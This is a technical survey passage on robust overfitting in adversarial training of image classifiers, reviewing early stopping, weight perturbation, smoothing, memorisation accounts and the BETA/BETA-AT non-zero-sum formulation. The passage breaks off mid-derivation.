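In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) found a similar curve for a smaller network, PreAct ResNet-18. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, when its accuracy under the PGD-10 attack was about 60% on training images. By epoch 200, its accuracy under the attack was 84% on training images but only 43% on test images.

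Rice and colleagues saw the same pattern on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset | Budget | Network | Lowest robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
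| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | PreAct ResNet-18 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The ImageNet result is rougher than the others. Rice and colleagues started from a published network with a robust error of 66.4% instead of training one from scratch. Further training first lowered the error to 62.7%, then raised it substantially. Over the last five epochs, the error had a standard deviation of 8.9 points.

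Robust overfitting also appeared with a limit on the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm, its overall length, instead of on the largest change to any one value. With this limit, robust error on CIFAR-10 rose from 28.4% to 31.1%.

### Why early stopping matched newer methods

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Their published code lowered the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped after epoch 76, close to the best time to stop. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

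They then tested the best checkpoint of standard adversarial training with the attack from the TRADES paper and found a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Their own, slightly stronger attack gave 43.2% for standard adversarial training and 45.0% for TRADES. Much of the apparent progress could therefore have come from comparing a new method near its peak with an old one past its peak. The network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 54.2% under twenty-step PGD, which was closer to the end-of-training figure than to the early-stopped one.

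Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score gives it an unfair advantage, because test images should play no part in training. To measure the effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to decide when to stop. On PreAct ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the best test score. Both figures are higher than 43.2% because the network is smaller.

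Early stopping often sacrifices some clean accuracy, because the network is still improving on clean images when training stops. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later reported that a ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 83.75% at its best checkpoint and 84.82% at the end of training.

### Schedules, model size and standard remedies

Robust overfitting began just after the learning rate dropped, so Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules on PreAct ResNet-18. Three lowered the rate gradually, either in many small steps, linearly or along a cosine curve, and a fourth, cyclic schedule raised it before lowering it. Robust overfitting occurred with all four, and none reached as low an error as the schedule with a sudden drop. Adjusting the size of that drop helped slightly. A rate of 0.006 after epoch 100 reduced the best error from 46.7% to 46.0%.

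Robust overfitting does not require a drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust error began to rise before any drop. The ImageNet network in the table deteriorated with the learning rate held constant at 0.001. These cases suggest that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is low enough, whether it starts low or is lowered during training.

Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. As width increased, the final error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent that also occurs in ordinary training. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena, because extra width eventually lowered the robust error while longer training continued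 to raise it.

They also tested common remedies for overfitting on PreAct ResNet-18, tuning each one. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties discourage large weights. Cutout hides a square patch of each image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The last method added 500,000 unlabelled images and used an ordinary classifier to label them.

| Method | Lowest robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) |
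|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 (51.4 in the paper's appendix) |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

For early stopping, the second figure is the error at the stopping point. None of the other methods beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Very strong weight penalties removed the gap in error between training and test images, but only by making the network worse on both. Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and they still had to be combined with it, because robust test error fluctuated by almost ten points from epoch to epoch even after training error had levelled off.

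### Perturbing the weights

Wu and colleagues measured how the adversarial loss changes when a network's weights change slightly. They moved the weights in a random direction and ran PGD again on the altered network. Earlier researchers had reused adversarial examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss because those examples aren't tailored to the altered network.

Before the best checkpoint, changing the weights barely changed the loss. After it, the loss rose more and more steeply as the weights changed, and the gap between training and test robustness grew. Across methods, including TRADES and MART, a flatter loss also went with a smaller gap. This correlation did not establish that sharpness caused the overfitting, so the next experiment flattened the loss directly.

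Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second attack, this time on the weights $w$:

$$\min_w \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\eta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(w+v, x_i+\eta_i, y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

For each update, the algorithm runs PGD on a batch of images. It then moves the weights one step in the direction that most increases the average loss on the batch, within the limit set by $\gamma$. It computes the training gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them. With $\gamma = 0.005$, a layer's weights may move by up to 0.5% of their overall size. The limit is relative because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can leave the network's output unchanged. The extra step adds about 8% to training time.

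For PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AWP raised the best robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.79% to 55.39%. In separate runs, accuracy at the end of training was 54.73% with AWP ($\gamma = 0.01$) and 44.44% without it. AWP left more overfitting on SVHN, where robust accuracy still fell from 59.12% to 55.87%.

A flat loss landscape did not by itself guarantee high robustness on test images. Random weight changes could flatten the landscape about as much as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), but they had to be 200 times larger, which made the network hard to train and less robust on test images. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape of the methods compared but not the highest test robustness, because the network had learned less from the training images.

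AWP removes most of the robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 while keeping the game zero-sum. The attack on the images, the attack on the weights and the classifier all use the same cross-entropy loss.

### Smoothing the predictions and the weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined two kinds of smoothing. They smoothed predictions with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the probabilities of an already trained "teacher" as well as the labels.

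AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the loss as a weighted sum of three terms: the usual adversarial loss, a distillation loss from an adversarially trained teacher, and another from an ordinarily trained teacher. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the network can always lower its cross-entropy by becoming more confident in that class. If a teacher instead gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the distillation loss is lowest when the network matches them, and any further confidence in the correct class raises it.

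For the weights, Chen and colleagues used stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from different points in training to produce the final network. They reported that the combination improved clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points across their experiments, but robust accuracy by only 0.22 to 2.03 points.

Later experiments made weight averaging look less reliable as a remedy. Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, used a moving average, updated after every training step by

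$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta.$$

Weight averaging improved robustness, but after the learning rate dropped, the averaged network also began to overfit. This is unsurprising, because the contribution of old weights to the average shrinks with each update. With $\tau = 0.9995$ and batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, weights from more than ten epochs ago make up only about 14% of the average, so after 100 epochs of overfitting, the average consists mostly of overfitted weights.

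*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) adds that the benefit of weight averaging depends on its decay rate and starting epoch. Chen and colleagues began averaging at the first learning-rate drop, which is when overfitting starts. The label-noise paper also reports that distillation from a robust teacher could reduce robust overfitting without weight averaging, given the right settings.

Activation functions, the nonlinear functions that a network applies to the outputs of its layers, also affect overfitting. Singla, Singla and colleagues found in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that activation functions with low curvature significantly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

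### Memorising hard examples

Distillation might work because the original labels assign too much certainty to one class, an idea Dong and colleagues used in their explanation of robust overfitting. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attacker can push them towards the wrong side. A label that assigns complete certainty to one class at every point within the attack budget may then be effectively wrong, even though it names the right object. They argued that networks eventually memorise these labels and so lose robustness on new images.

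"Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training" showed that a network can memorise adversarial examples by training on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising individual images. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. Standard adversarial training converged only when it started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the adversarial loss. The network had enough capacity in both cases, but unstable gradients had kept standard adversarial training from converging.

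Two further observations supported their account of robust overfitting. It did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where attacks can move fewer images to the decision boundary. Also, largely the same images were hard for two networks trained from different random starts. Kendall's rank correlation between the networks' losses was 0.85, so they ordered about 92% of image pairs the same way. This is good evidence that difficulty is a property of the images, but it does not show that memorising the hard ones causes robust overfitting.

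One remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each training image. After each epoch, the average keeps 90% of its old value and takes 10% from the new prediction. The training loss penalises the squared distance between this average and the current prediction on the attacked image. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, a sudden jump to near certainty therefore incurs a large penalty. With temporal ensembling, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.59% at the best checkpoint to 49.62% at the last, compared with a fall from 47.74% to 41.84% under standard adversarial training.

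*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports part of this account. It finds that hard examples become harder to learn as the budget grows, and that adversarial training learns them mainly by memorisation.

### Examples that have become too easy

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, tested the opposite possibility, that examples with a small loss are responsible for robust overfitting. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and measured each training example's loss. At small budgets, nearly all losses were small and there was no robust overfitting. At large budgets, many losses were small and many were large.

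They then removed training examples according to their loss, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed high-loss examples from about epoch 100 onwards, but removing low-loss examples from the start of training eliminated it. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped.

Some of the harmful examples in this account may be the same hard examples that Dong and colleagues blamed, because a hard image starts with a large loss and ends with a small one if the network memorises it. The two accounts still partly disagree, because if the hardest images were the main cause, removing those with the largest losses at epoch 100 should have helped.

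The removal experiment also has a less specific interpretation, because dropping each example once the network fits it well amounts to early stopping for that example. The experiment shows that robust overfitting depends on continuing to fit such examples, but it doesn't show why this is harmful.

To avoid discarding training data, Yu and colleagues developed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which raises an example's loss when that loss falls below a threshold. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class, so MLCAT intervenes long before the network is confident. One version perturbs the weights as AWP does, but only to raise the loss on the small-loss examples. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that on ResNet-18, the share of training examples with a loss below 0.5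 grew to more than 40% after the first learning-rate drop under standard adversarial training, but was about 20% with this version of MLCAT.

The other version scales each small loss up to the threshold. Its results on PreAct ResNet-18 show why a small gap between checkpoints is not enough.

| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy (%) | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
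| Standard adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, scaled loss | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, perturbed weights | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling appears to cure robust overfitting and improve robustness under PGD-20, but under AutoAttack the network is far less robust than the one it was meant to improve. Yu and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to attacks that rescale the logits. The scaling factor may explain that sensitivity. The gradient of cross-entropy normally shrinks as the network becomes confident, but the factor grows at nearly the same rate. When the correct class has a probability of 99%, the loss is about 0.01 and the factor is about 150, so training still pushes that class's logit up strongly. Very large logits can then hide the gradients that PGD needs.

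Li and Spratling (2022) offer another explanation, attributing robust overfitting to minimising the loss on clean images, and report that penalising the loss gradients reduces the overfitting. Consistent with this, *Boundary Adversarial Examples* reports that adding clean cross-entropy to MLCAT or temporal ensembling raised clean accuracy, lowered robust accuracy and increased the share of examples with small losses.

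### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks can fail more suddenly. In catastrophic overfitting, a network still resists the single-step attack used in training but loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The steepest part of the fall, measured with checkpoints every 25 batches, took 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% between two checkpoints, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0, so the training attack no longer pointed towards the changes that could fool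 the network.

Pan also moved the weights in a straight line from their moving average, which was still robust, to those of the collapsed network. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. The loss therefore gave the optimizer almost no signal to reverse the change. Resetting the weights to the average whenever validation robustness dropped prevented the collapse in every run of a modified training method, but did not work for plain FGSM training.

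Rice and colleagues had already distinguished catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack used in training. When they used a smaller FGSM step to avoid catastrophic overfitting, robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. They concluded that robust overfitting concerns how well robustness generalizes to new data, not the strength of the training attack.

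### What an explanation has to cover

A satisfactory explanation of robust overfitting has to account for the large gap in robust accuracy between training and test images, which reached 41 points for PreAct ResNet-18. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, describe the same split in the cross-entropy, which keeps falling on training examples but eventually rises on test examples. Showing that the training loss is a poor substitute for the error rate is therefore not enough, because that mismatch also exists on training images, where robust accuracy continues to improve.

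Any explanation must also account for why robust test accuracy improves sharply when the learning rate drops and only then declines. The memorisation account fits this timing if the network learns general patterns first and individual hard images later. The loss also becomes sharper in the same period, which describes how the network changes but does not explain what starts the change.

Ordinary training on the same images rarely has this problem. Longer training usually does no harm, and Wu and colleagues reported a gap of under 10 points between training and test accuracy. In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) derived a similar contrast for a simpler model that fits a smooth function by minimising squared error. In the cases they analysed, adversarial training without enough regularisation had a larger error on new data than ordinary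 regression, while the right amount of regularisation reduced that error. They used squared error for both the training loss and the evaluation, so overfitting can arise without a mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error. However, they measured error on clean inputs, so the result does not directly explain a loss of robustness.

Adversarial training also differs from ordinary training by degree, depending on how far the attacker can change the image. Dong and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found no robust overfitting when this limit was small, even though the attacker and the classifier still shared one loss. If the shared loss causes robust overfitting, its effect must depend on the size of the limit.

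## The non-zero-sum formulation of 2023 and its algorithm

Robey and colleagues released their proposal as a preprint in June 2023 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They argued that cross-entropy suits the classifier, which minimises the loss, but is the wrong objective for the attacker. They therefore returned to the original game and derived a usable objective for each player separately.

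### Splitting the game in two

Let $e(\theta,\eta)$ be the 0-1 loss at the altered input $x+\eta$. In the original game, the classifier minimises the average of the largest $e(\theta,\eta)$ within the budget. A maximum is just the value at a maximiser, so the same problem has a bilevel form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[e(\theta,\eta^*)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} e(\theta,\eta),$$

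with a separate $\eta^*$ for each training example. The game is still zero-sum and has the same solutions. But the two players' objectives now appear in different places, so it is possible to replace one and keep the other. In the min-max form a single loss serves both players, and anyone who replaces it changes both objectives.

Both the attacker's and the defender's objectives need replacing, because gradient methods cannot handle the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy is safe for the defender because it is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so minimising it also limits the error. But an attacker who maximises an upper bound may leave the error at 0, since the bound can rise without the 0-1 loss rising. The attacker would do better to maximise a lower bound, because if that bound exceeds 0, the 0-1 loss must be 1. Robey and colleagues concluded that the attacker and defender must have different objectives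 for the guarantees to hold.

### Weak attackers and ineffective defenders

Their complaint about "weak attackers" is that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not be an adversarial example even when one exists. If $\eta_{CE}$ maximises the cross-entropy $L$ exactly, all that follows from the upper bound is

$$e(\theta,\eta_{CE}) \le \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\eta, y),$$

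and the right side can be very large while the left side is 0.

Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), gives a simple example with ten classes. Suppose one allowed change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. Only the second change causes an error, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, against 2.21 for the first, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first. The gap grows with the number of classes, $K$, because the first cross-entropy approaches $\log K$ as the probabilities approach equality, while the second stays near $\log 2$.

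Robey and colleagues' complaint about "ineffective defenders" builds on this. They argued that if the attacker can miss errors within reach, training on its examples does not guarantee any improvement in robustness, and standard adversarial training does not minimise the worst-case error. They added that it "should not be surprising" that classifiers trained this way overfit, but they did not derive this. Mądry and colleagues' guarantee still holds for inputs where the exact maximum of the cross-entropy is small enough.

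### The negative margin

The replacement for the attacker's objective is the negative margin. For each wrong class $j$, it is the score of that class minus the score of the correct class at the altered input:

$$M_j(\eta) = f_\theta(x+\eta)_j - f_\theta(x+\eta)_y.$$

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the negative margins of the second and third classes are −1 and −2. A positive value for any wrong class means the classifier has made a mistake. Unlike the 0-1 loss, the negative margin changes smoothly with the input almost everywhere, so an attacker can follow its gradient.

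In Proposition 1, $\eta^*$ and $j^*$ are the perturbation and wrong class that together give the largest negative margin within the budget. If this margin is positive, $x+\eta^*$ is an adversarial example, and if it is zero or negative, no adversarial example exists for $x$. In both cases, $\eta^*$ also maximises the 0-1 loss.

The proof uses only the definition. If the largest negative margin is positive, then at $x+\eta^*$ class $j^*$ has a higher score than the correct class, so the prediction is wrong and the 0-1 loss is 1. The loss cannot exceed 1, so $\eta^*$ maximises it. If the largest negative margin is below zero, every wrong class scores lower than the correct one at every allowed perturbation. The 0-1 loss is then 0 for all allowed perturbations, so every one of them is a maximiser, including $\eta^*$.

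The proof by Robey and colleagues omits the case in which the largest negative margin is exactly zero. In that case, some perturbation makes a wrong class's score equal to the correct class's, but none makes it higher, so the outcome depends on how the classifier breaks ties. The proposition holds as stated if ties go to the correct class, but an adversarial example may exist if a wrong class can win a tie. Exact ties are so rare in trained networks that the omission makes little practical difference.

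The negative margin can exceed 1, so it is not strictly a lower bound on the 0-1 loss. The argument relies on its sign, which is enough to determine whether an error is possible. Robey and colleagues therefore describe the attacker's new problem as equivalent to the old one, not as a relaxation of it. The equivalence holds for any classifier, but it concerns exact maximisers, which a gradient attack on a deep network only approximates.

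Cross-entropy depends on the same margins in a different way:

$$L(\theta,x+\eta,y) = \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y} e^{M_j(\eta)}\Big).$$

With two classes, there is only one margin, the wrong class's score minus the correct class's. Cross-entropy increases with this margin, so the same perturbation maximizes both. With three or more classes, cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes, but misclassification requires only one of them to score higher than the correct class. The perturbation that maximizes cross-entropy therefore may not maximize the largest margin.

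### The problem that BETA-AT tries to solve

For the trainer, Robey and colleagues kept cross-entropy. Once the attacker has chosen $\eta^*$, the trainer faces ordinary supervised learning on altered inputs, where an upper bound on the error is the usual substitute. The complete formulation is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\eta^*,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} \; \max_{j\ne y} M_j(\eta).$$

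The attacker's and trainer's objectives are no longer opposites when there are three or more classes. Among the wrong classes, the attacker's objective counts only the leading one, while the trainer's loss also depends on the probability assigned to the others. Unlike MART, which kept the cross-entropy attacker and changed the trainer's loss, this formulation changes only the attacker's objective.

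By Proposition 1, the 0-1 loss at $\eta^*$ equals the worst-case 0-1 loss. So if the attacker finds $\eta^*$ exactly, the trainer's average base-2 cross-entropy is an upper bound on the robust error.

The maximum over classes in the constraint has kinks wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. To avoid them, Robey and colleagues reversed the order of the two maximisations, which does not affect the result. The attacker first solves $K-1$ separate problems, one per wrong class. Each objective is smooth apart from any kinks in the network itself. The attacker then keeps the perturbation with the largest negative margin.

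Other researchers had already separated the attacker's objective from the classifier's. Robey and colleagues called the bilevel fast training method of Yihua Zhang and colleagues "pseudo-bilevel" because its attack problem depends on a random starting point as well as on the weights. They also described as similar in spirit an earlier method for two-class problems, in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy.

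### An example with three classes

Robey and colleagues illustrated the difference with a linear classifier on two-dimensional inputs. Its scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input is $(0,-1)$, the correct class is 1, and the attacker may move the input by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.8.

| | No attack | Cross-entropy attacker | Margin attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0, 0) | (0, 0.8) | (0.566, 0.566) |
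| Altered input | (0, −1) | (0, −0.2) | (0.566, −0.434) |
| Scores | (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) |
| Largest negative margin | −1 | −0.2 | 0.13 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Prediction | class 1 (correct) | class 1 (correct) | class 3 (wrong) |

For class 3, the margin attacker moves along the diagonal, where the negative margin $x_1+x_2$ rises fastest. Moving 0.8 this way adds 0.566 to each coordinate and raises the negative margin from −1 to 0.13. By symmetry, an attack on class 2 uses $(-0.566, 0.566)$ and reaches the same value.

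The cross-entropy attacker maximises $\log(1+e^{x_2-x_1}+e^{x_2+x_1})$. Raising $x_2$ increases the scores of both wrong classes relative to class 1, while raising $x_1$ increases class 3's relative score and decreases class 2's. Suppose the attacker uses the full budget and turns away from the vertical by a small angle $\phi$, in radians. The logarithm of the sum of the two exponential terms loses about $0.4\phi^2$ because the input rises less, and gains only about $0.32\phi^2$ because one wrong class pulls ahead of the other. Larger turns do not increase the loss either, so the attacker goes straight up. The two wrong classes then share the gain, and neither overtakes class 1.

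A better optimiser would not help, because $(0, 0.8)$ is the exact maximum of the cross-entropy. The same thing happens at any budget between about 0.71 and 1. Below that range no perturbation can cause an error, and above it both attackers succeed.

### BETA, line by line

The attack algorithm is the Best Targeted Attack, or BETA. Its inputs are an image with its label, the budget, the classifier, the number of classes and the number of steps $T$. It works as follows:

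1. For each class $j$, draw a random starting perturbation $\eta_j$ within the budget that also keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.
2. For each class, compute the gradient of $M_j$ at $x+\eta_j$ and let an optimiser move $\eta_j$ in a direction that raises $M_j$.
3. Project the result back into the allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each class has had $T$ updates.
5. Compare the final negative margins of the wrong classes and return the perturbation with the largest.

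Suppose an image shows a ship, and the attacks aimed at "frog", "truck" and "aeroplane" end with negative margins of −0.8, 0.3 and 1.1, with all others lower. BETA returns the perturbation aimed at "aeroplane" because its negative margin is the highest. If every attack fails and the highest negative margin is −0.4, BETA still returns the corresponding perturbation, so training always uses an altered image.

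Step 2 can use any standard optimiser. Robey and colleagues mention RMSprop, which divides each part of the gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam, which also averages the gradient itself over recent steps. Neither needs Auto-PGD's rules for halving the step size and returning to an earlier point.

Two details of the published pseudocode need care in implementation. The loops run over all $K$ classes, but the negative margin for the correct class is always 0, so its gradient is also 0 and only $K-1$ of the attacks have any effect. The pseudocode also initializes and projects $\eta_j$ as if it were the perturbed image, while the margin formula treats it as the perturbation, so working code has to use one convention throughout.

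### BETA-AT, line by line

BETA adversarial training, or BETA-AT, puts this attack inside an ordinary training loop:

1. Draw a training image at random, or in practice a small batch.
2. Run BETA against the current weights to obtain $\eta^*$.
3. Compute the cross-entropy at $x+\eta^*$.
4. Take the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, update them, and return to step 1.

The weight update treats $\eta^*$ as fixed, as standard adversarial training does, so it omits the second part of the bilevel gradient, which reflects how $\eta^*$ changes with the weights. That part is zero for colour values that the attack holds firmly at the edge of the allowed range, because a slight change in the weights leaves them there. It is generally nonzero for values inside the range. Robey and colleagues suggested more sophisticated bilevel methods as future work.

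Treating the attack as fixed can also give the trainer a bad update when several attacks are equally good. In a lecture on the work of Robey and colleagues, their co-author Volkan Cevher gave a counterexample with the payoff $x\delta$, where the trainer chooses $x$ and the attacker chooses $\delta$ between −1 and 1. The worst case is $|x|$, so the trainer's best choice is $x=0$, where all values of $\delta$ tie. If the attacker happens to return $\delta=1$, a gradient step moves $x$ below 0, which raises the worst case.

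Cevher's example concerned the zero-sum problem, but BETA can produce ties too. In the three-class example, the attacks on classes 2 and 3 reach the same margin, and BETA returns only one of them, so the next weight update uses only that attack.

### The cost of one attack per class

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so BETA runs nine useful attacks on each image. With ten steps per attack, that takes 90 gradient computations, compared with 10 for PGD-10. Each method needs one more to update the weights, so BETA uses 91 in total and PGD-10 uses 11, a ratio of about eight. Over 200 epochs of 50,000 training images, the attacks alone would need 900 million gradient computations for BETA and 100 million for PGD-10. Even with five steps, BETA's attacks need 45 per image, more than PGD with 40 steps.

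The nine attacks are independent, so a computer with enough memory can run them in parallel. This shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the amount of computation, which grows with the number of classes. Ten steps per attack would take 990 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-100 and 9,990 on ImageNet.

Robey acknowledges that BETA-AT computes one candidate perturbation per class and then discards all but one. He presents the extra computation as a tradeoff for reducing robust overfitting and measuring robustness without heuristics.

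### What BETA took from MultiTargeted

The BETA attack was largely known already. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had introduced MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. MultiTargeted restarts PGD once for each wrong class and maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, as BETA does. The same difference is the numerator of the targeted loss that Croce and Hein later used in AutoAttack.

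The largest negative margin over all wrong classes, which appears in the final formulation, was also already known. Gowal and colleagues call it the "margin loss" and list it, along with cross-entropy, among the most common objectives for PGD. They found that the two performed about equally well for most models, though the margin loss did slightly better in some cases. This suggests that the exact failures of cross-entropy in the examples above are possible but not typical of ordinary attacks.

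The 2023 paper argued for attacking each wrong class separately because this makes the search for an adversarial example more reliable. In a simple example, the input is a single number and three classes have linear scores. As the number rises, class 1 gains on the correct class but can't catch up within the perturbation budget. As it falls, class 2 overtakes the correct class within the budget. An attack that maximises the margin loss from a random start has a 50% chance of starting where class 1 leads class 2, in which case it moves in the wrong direction and fails. Two random starts succeed 75% of the time, while running one attack against each wrong class always succeeds.

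Gowal and colleagues repeated this with a million random linear classifiers. With three classes and two starts, ordinary PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and MultiTargeted found one every time. When only one of the two wrong classes had an adversarial example, ordinary PGD succeeded in 92.39% of cases.

They also proved that MultiTargeted finds the best attack within $K-1$ restarts if the classifier is linear over the allowed range and that range is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each class's margin is then linear, so following its gradient leads to its highest value. The result does not hold for networks that are far from linear, and they constructed cases in which the ordinary margin loss does better.

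Their tests on trained networks fit this account. When each attack used 180,000 gradient computations per image, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 44.05% under MultiTargeted and 44.51% under tuned PGD. A TRADES network had 53.07% and 53.70%, respectively. On an MNIST network that behaved less linearly, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, with an accuracy of 88.21% compared with 88.43% under MultiTargeted.

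Robey and colleagues describe Proposition 1 as similar in spirit to Gowal and colleagues' theorem but more general, because it holds for any classifier. However, the theorem gives conditions under which a gradient search will find the largest margin, while Proposition 1 relates the largest margin to the error and does not establish whether a search will find it.

MultiTargeted is a test, so it can stop as soon as any step produces a misclassification, whereas BETA completes its attacks and returns the strongest example found, the one with the largest final margin, for use in training. Gowal and colleagues also allowed MultiTargeted to target only the wrong classes with the highest scores. With the same amount of computation, two targets were enough to beat tuned PGD on three of their four CIFAR-10 networks. Limiting BETA to two targets would reduce the gradient computations for ten steps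 from 90 to 20, but the attack could miss errors found only by targeting other classes.

The 2023 work was new in using this attack for training, in its general proposition linking the attack's objective to the 0-1 loss, and in its bilevel argument for still training the classifier with cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues had used their attack only to test trained networks.

### The smoothed variant

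BETA-AT discards eight of the nine perturbations it computes for a CIFAR-10 image. In an appendix, Robey and colleagues propose SBETA-AT, a version that trains on all nine.

Let $M_j$ now stand for the negative margin that the attack on class $j$ reaches with its own perturbation $\eta_j$. Choosing the largest margin is the same as choosing non-negative weights $\lambda_j$ that add up to 1 and maximise $\sum_j \lambda_j M_j$, since the best choice puts all the weight on the leader. The smoothed version adds a reward for spreading the weight:

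$$\max_\lambda \; \sum_{j\ne y} \lambda_j M_j - \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{j\ne y} \lambda_j\log\lambda_j.$$

The second sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights divided by $\mu$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the weight and largest when the weights are equal. The optimal weights are a softmax over the margins, $\lambda_j = e^{\mu M_j}/\sum_{k\ne y} e^{\mu M_k}$. The trainer minimises the weighted average of the cross-entropies, $\sum_{j\ne y}\lambda_j L(\theta,x+\eta_j,y)$.

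With $\mu=1$, for example, margins of 1, 0 and −1 receive weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\mu=10$, the first margin receives more than 99.99% of the weight, so the method is almost the same as BETA-AT. Equal margins receive equal weights, so the trainer no longer has to pick one of two tied attacks. The attacks take as much computation as before, but the trainer now computes nine losses per CIFAR-10 image instead of one.

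At the best weights, the smoothed objective equals

$$S = \frac{1}{\mu}\log\sum_{j\ne y} e^{\mu M_j}.$$

Robey and colleagues call this a lower bound on the largest margin and conclude that the attacker keeps its guarantee. It is actually an upper bound. If $m$ is the largest margin, the sum contains $e^{\mu m}$ plus other positive terms, so it is at least $e^{\mu m}$. Each of its $K-1$ terms is at most $e^{\mu m}$, so it is at most $(K-1)e^{\mu m}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\mu$ gives

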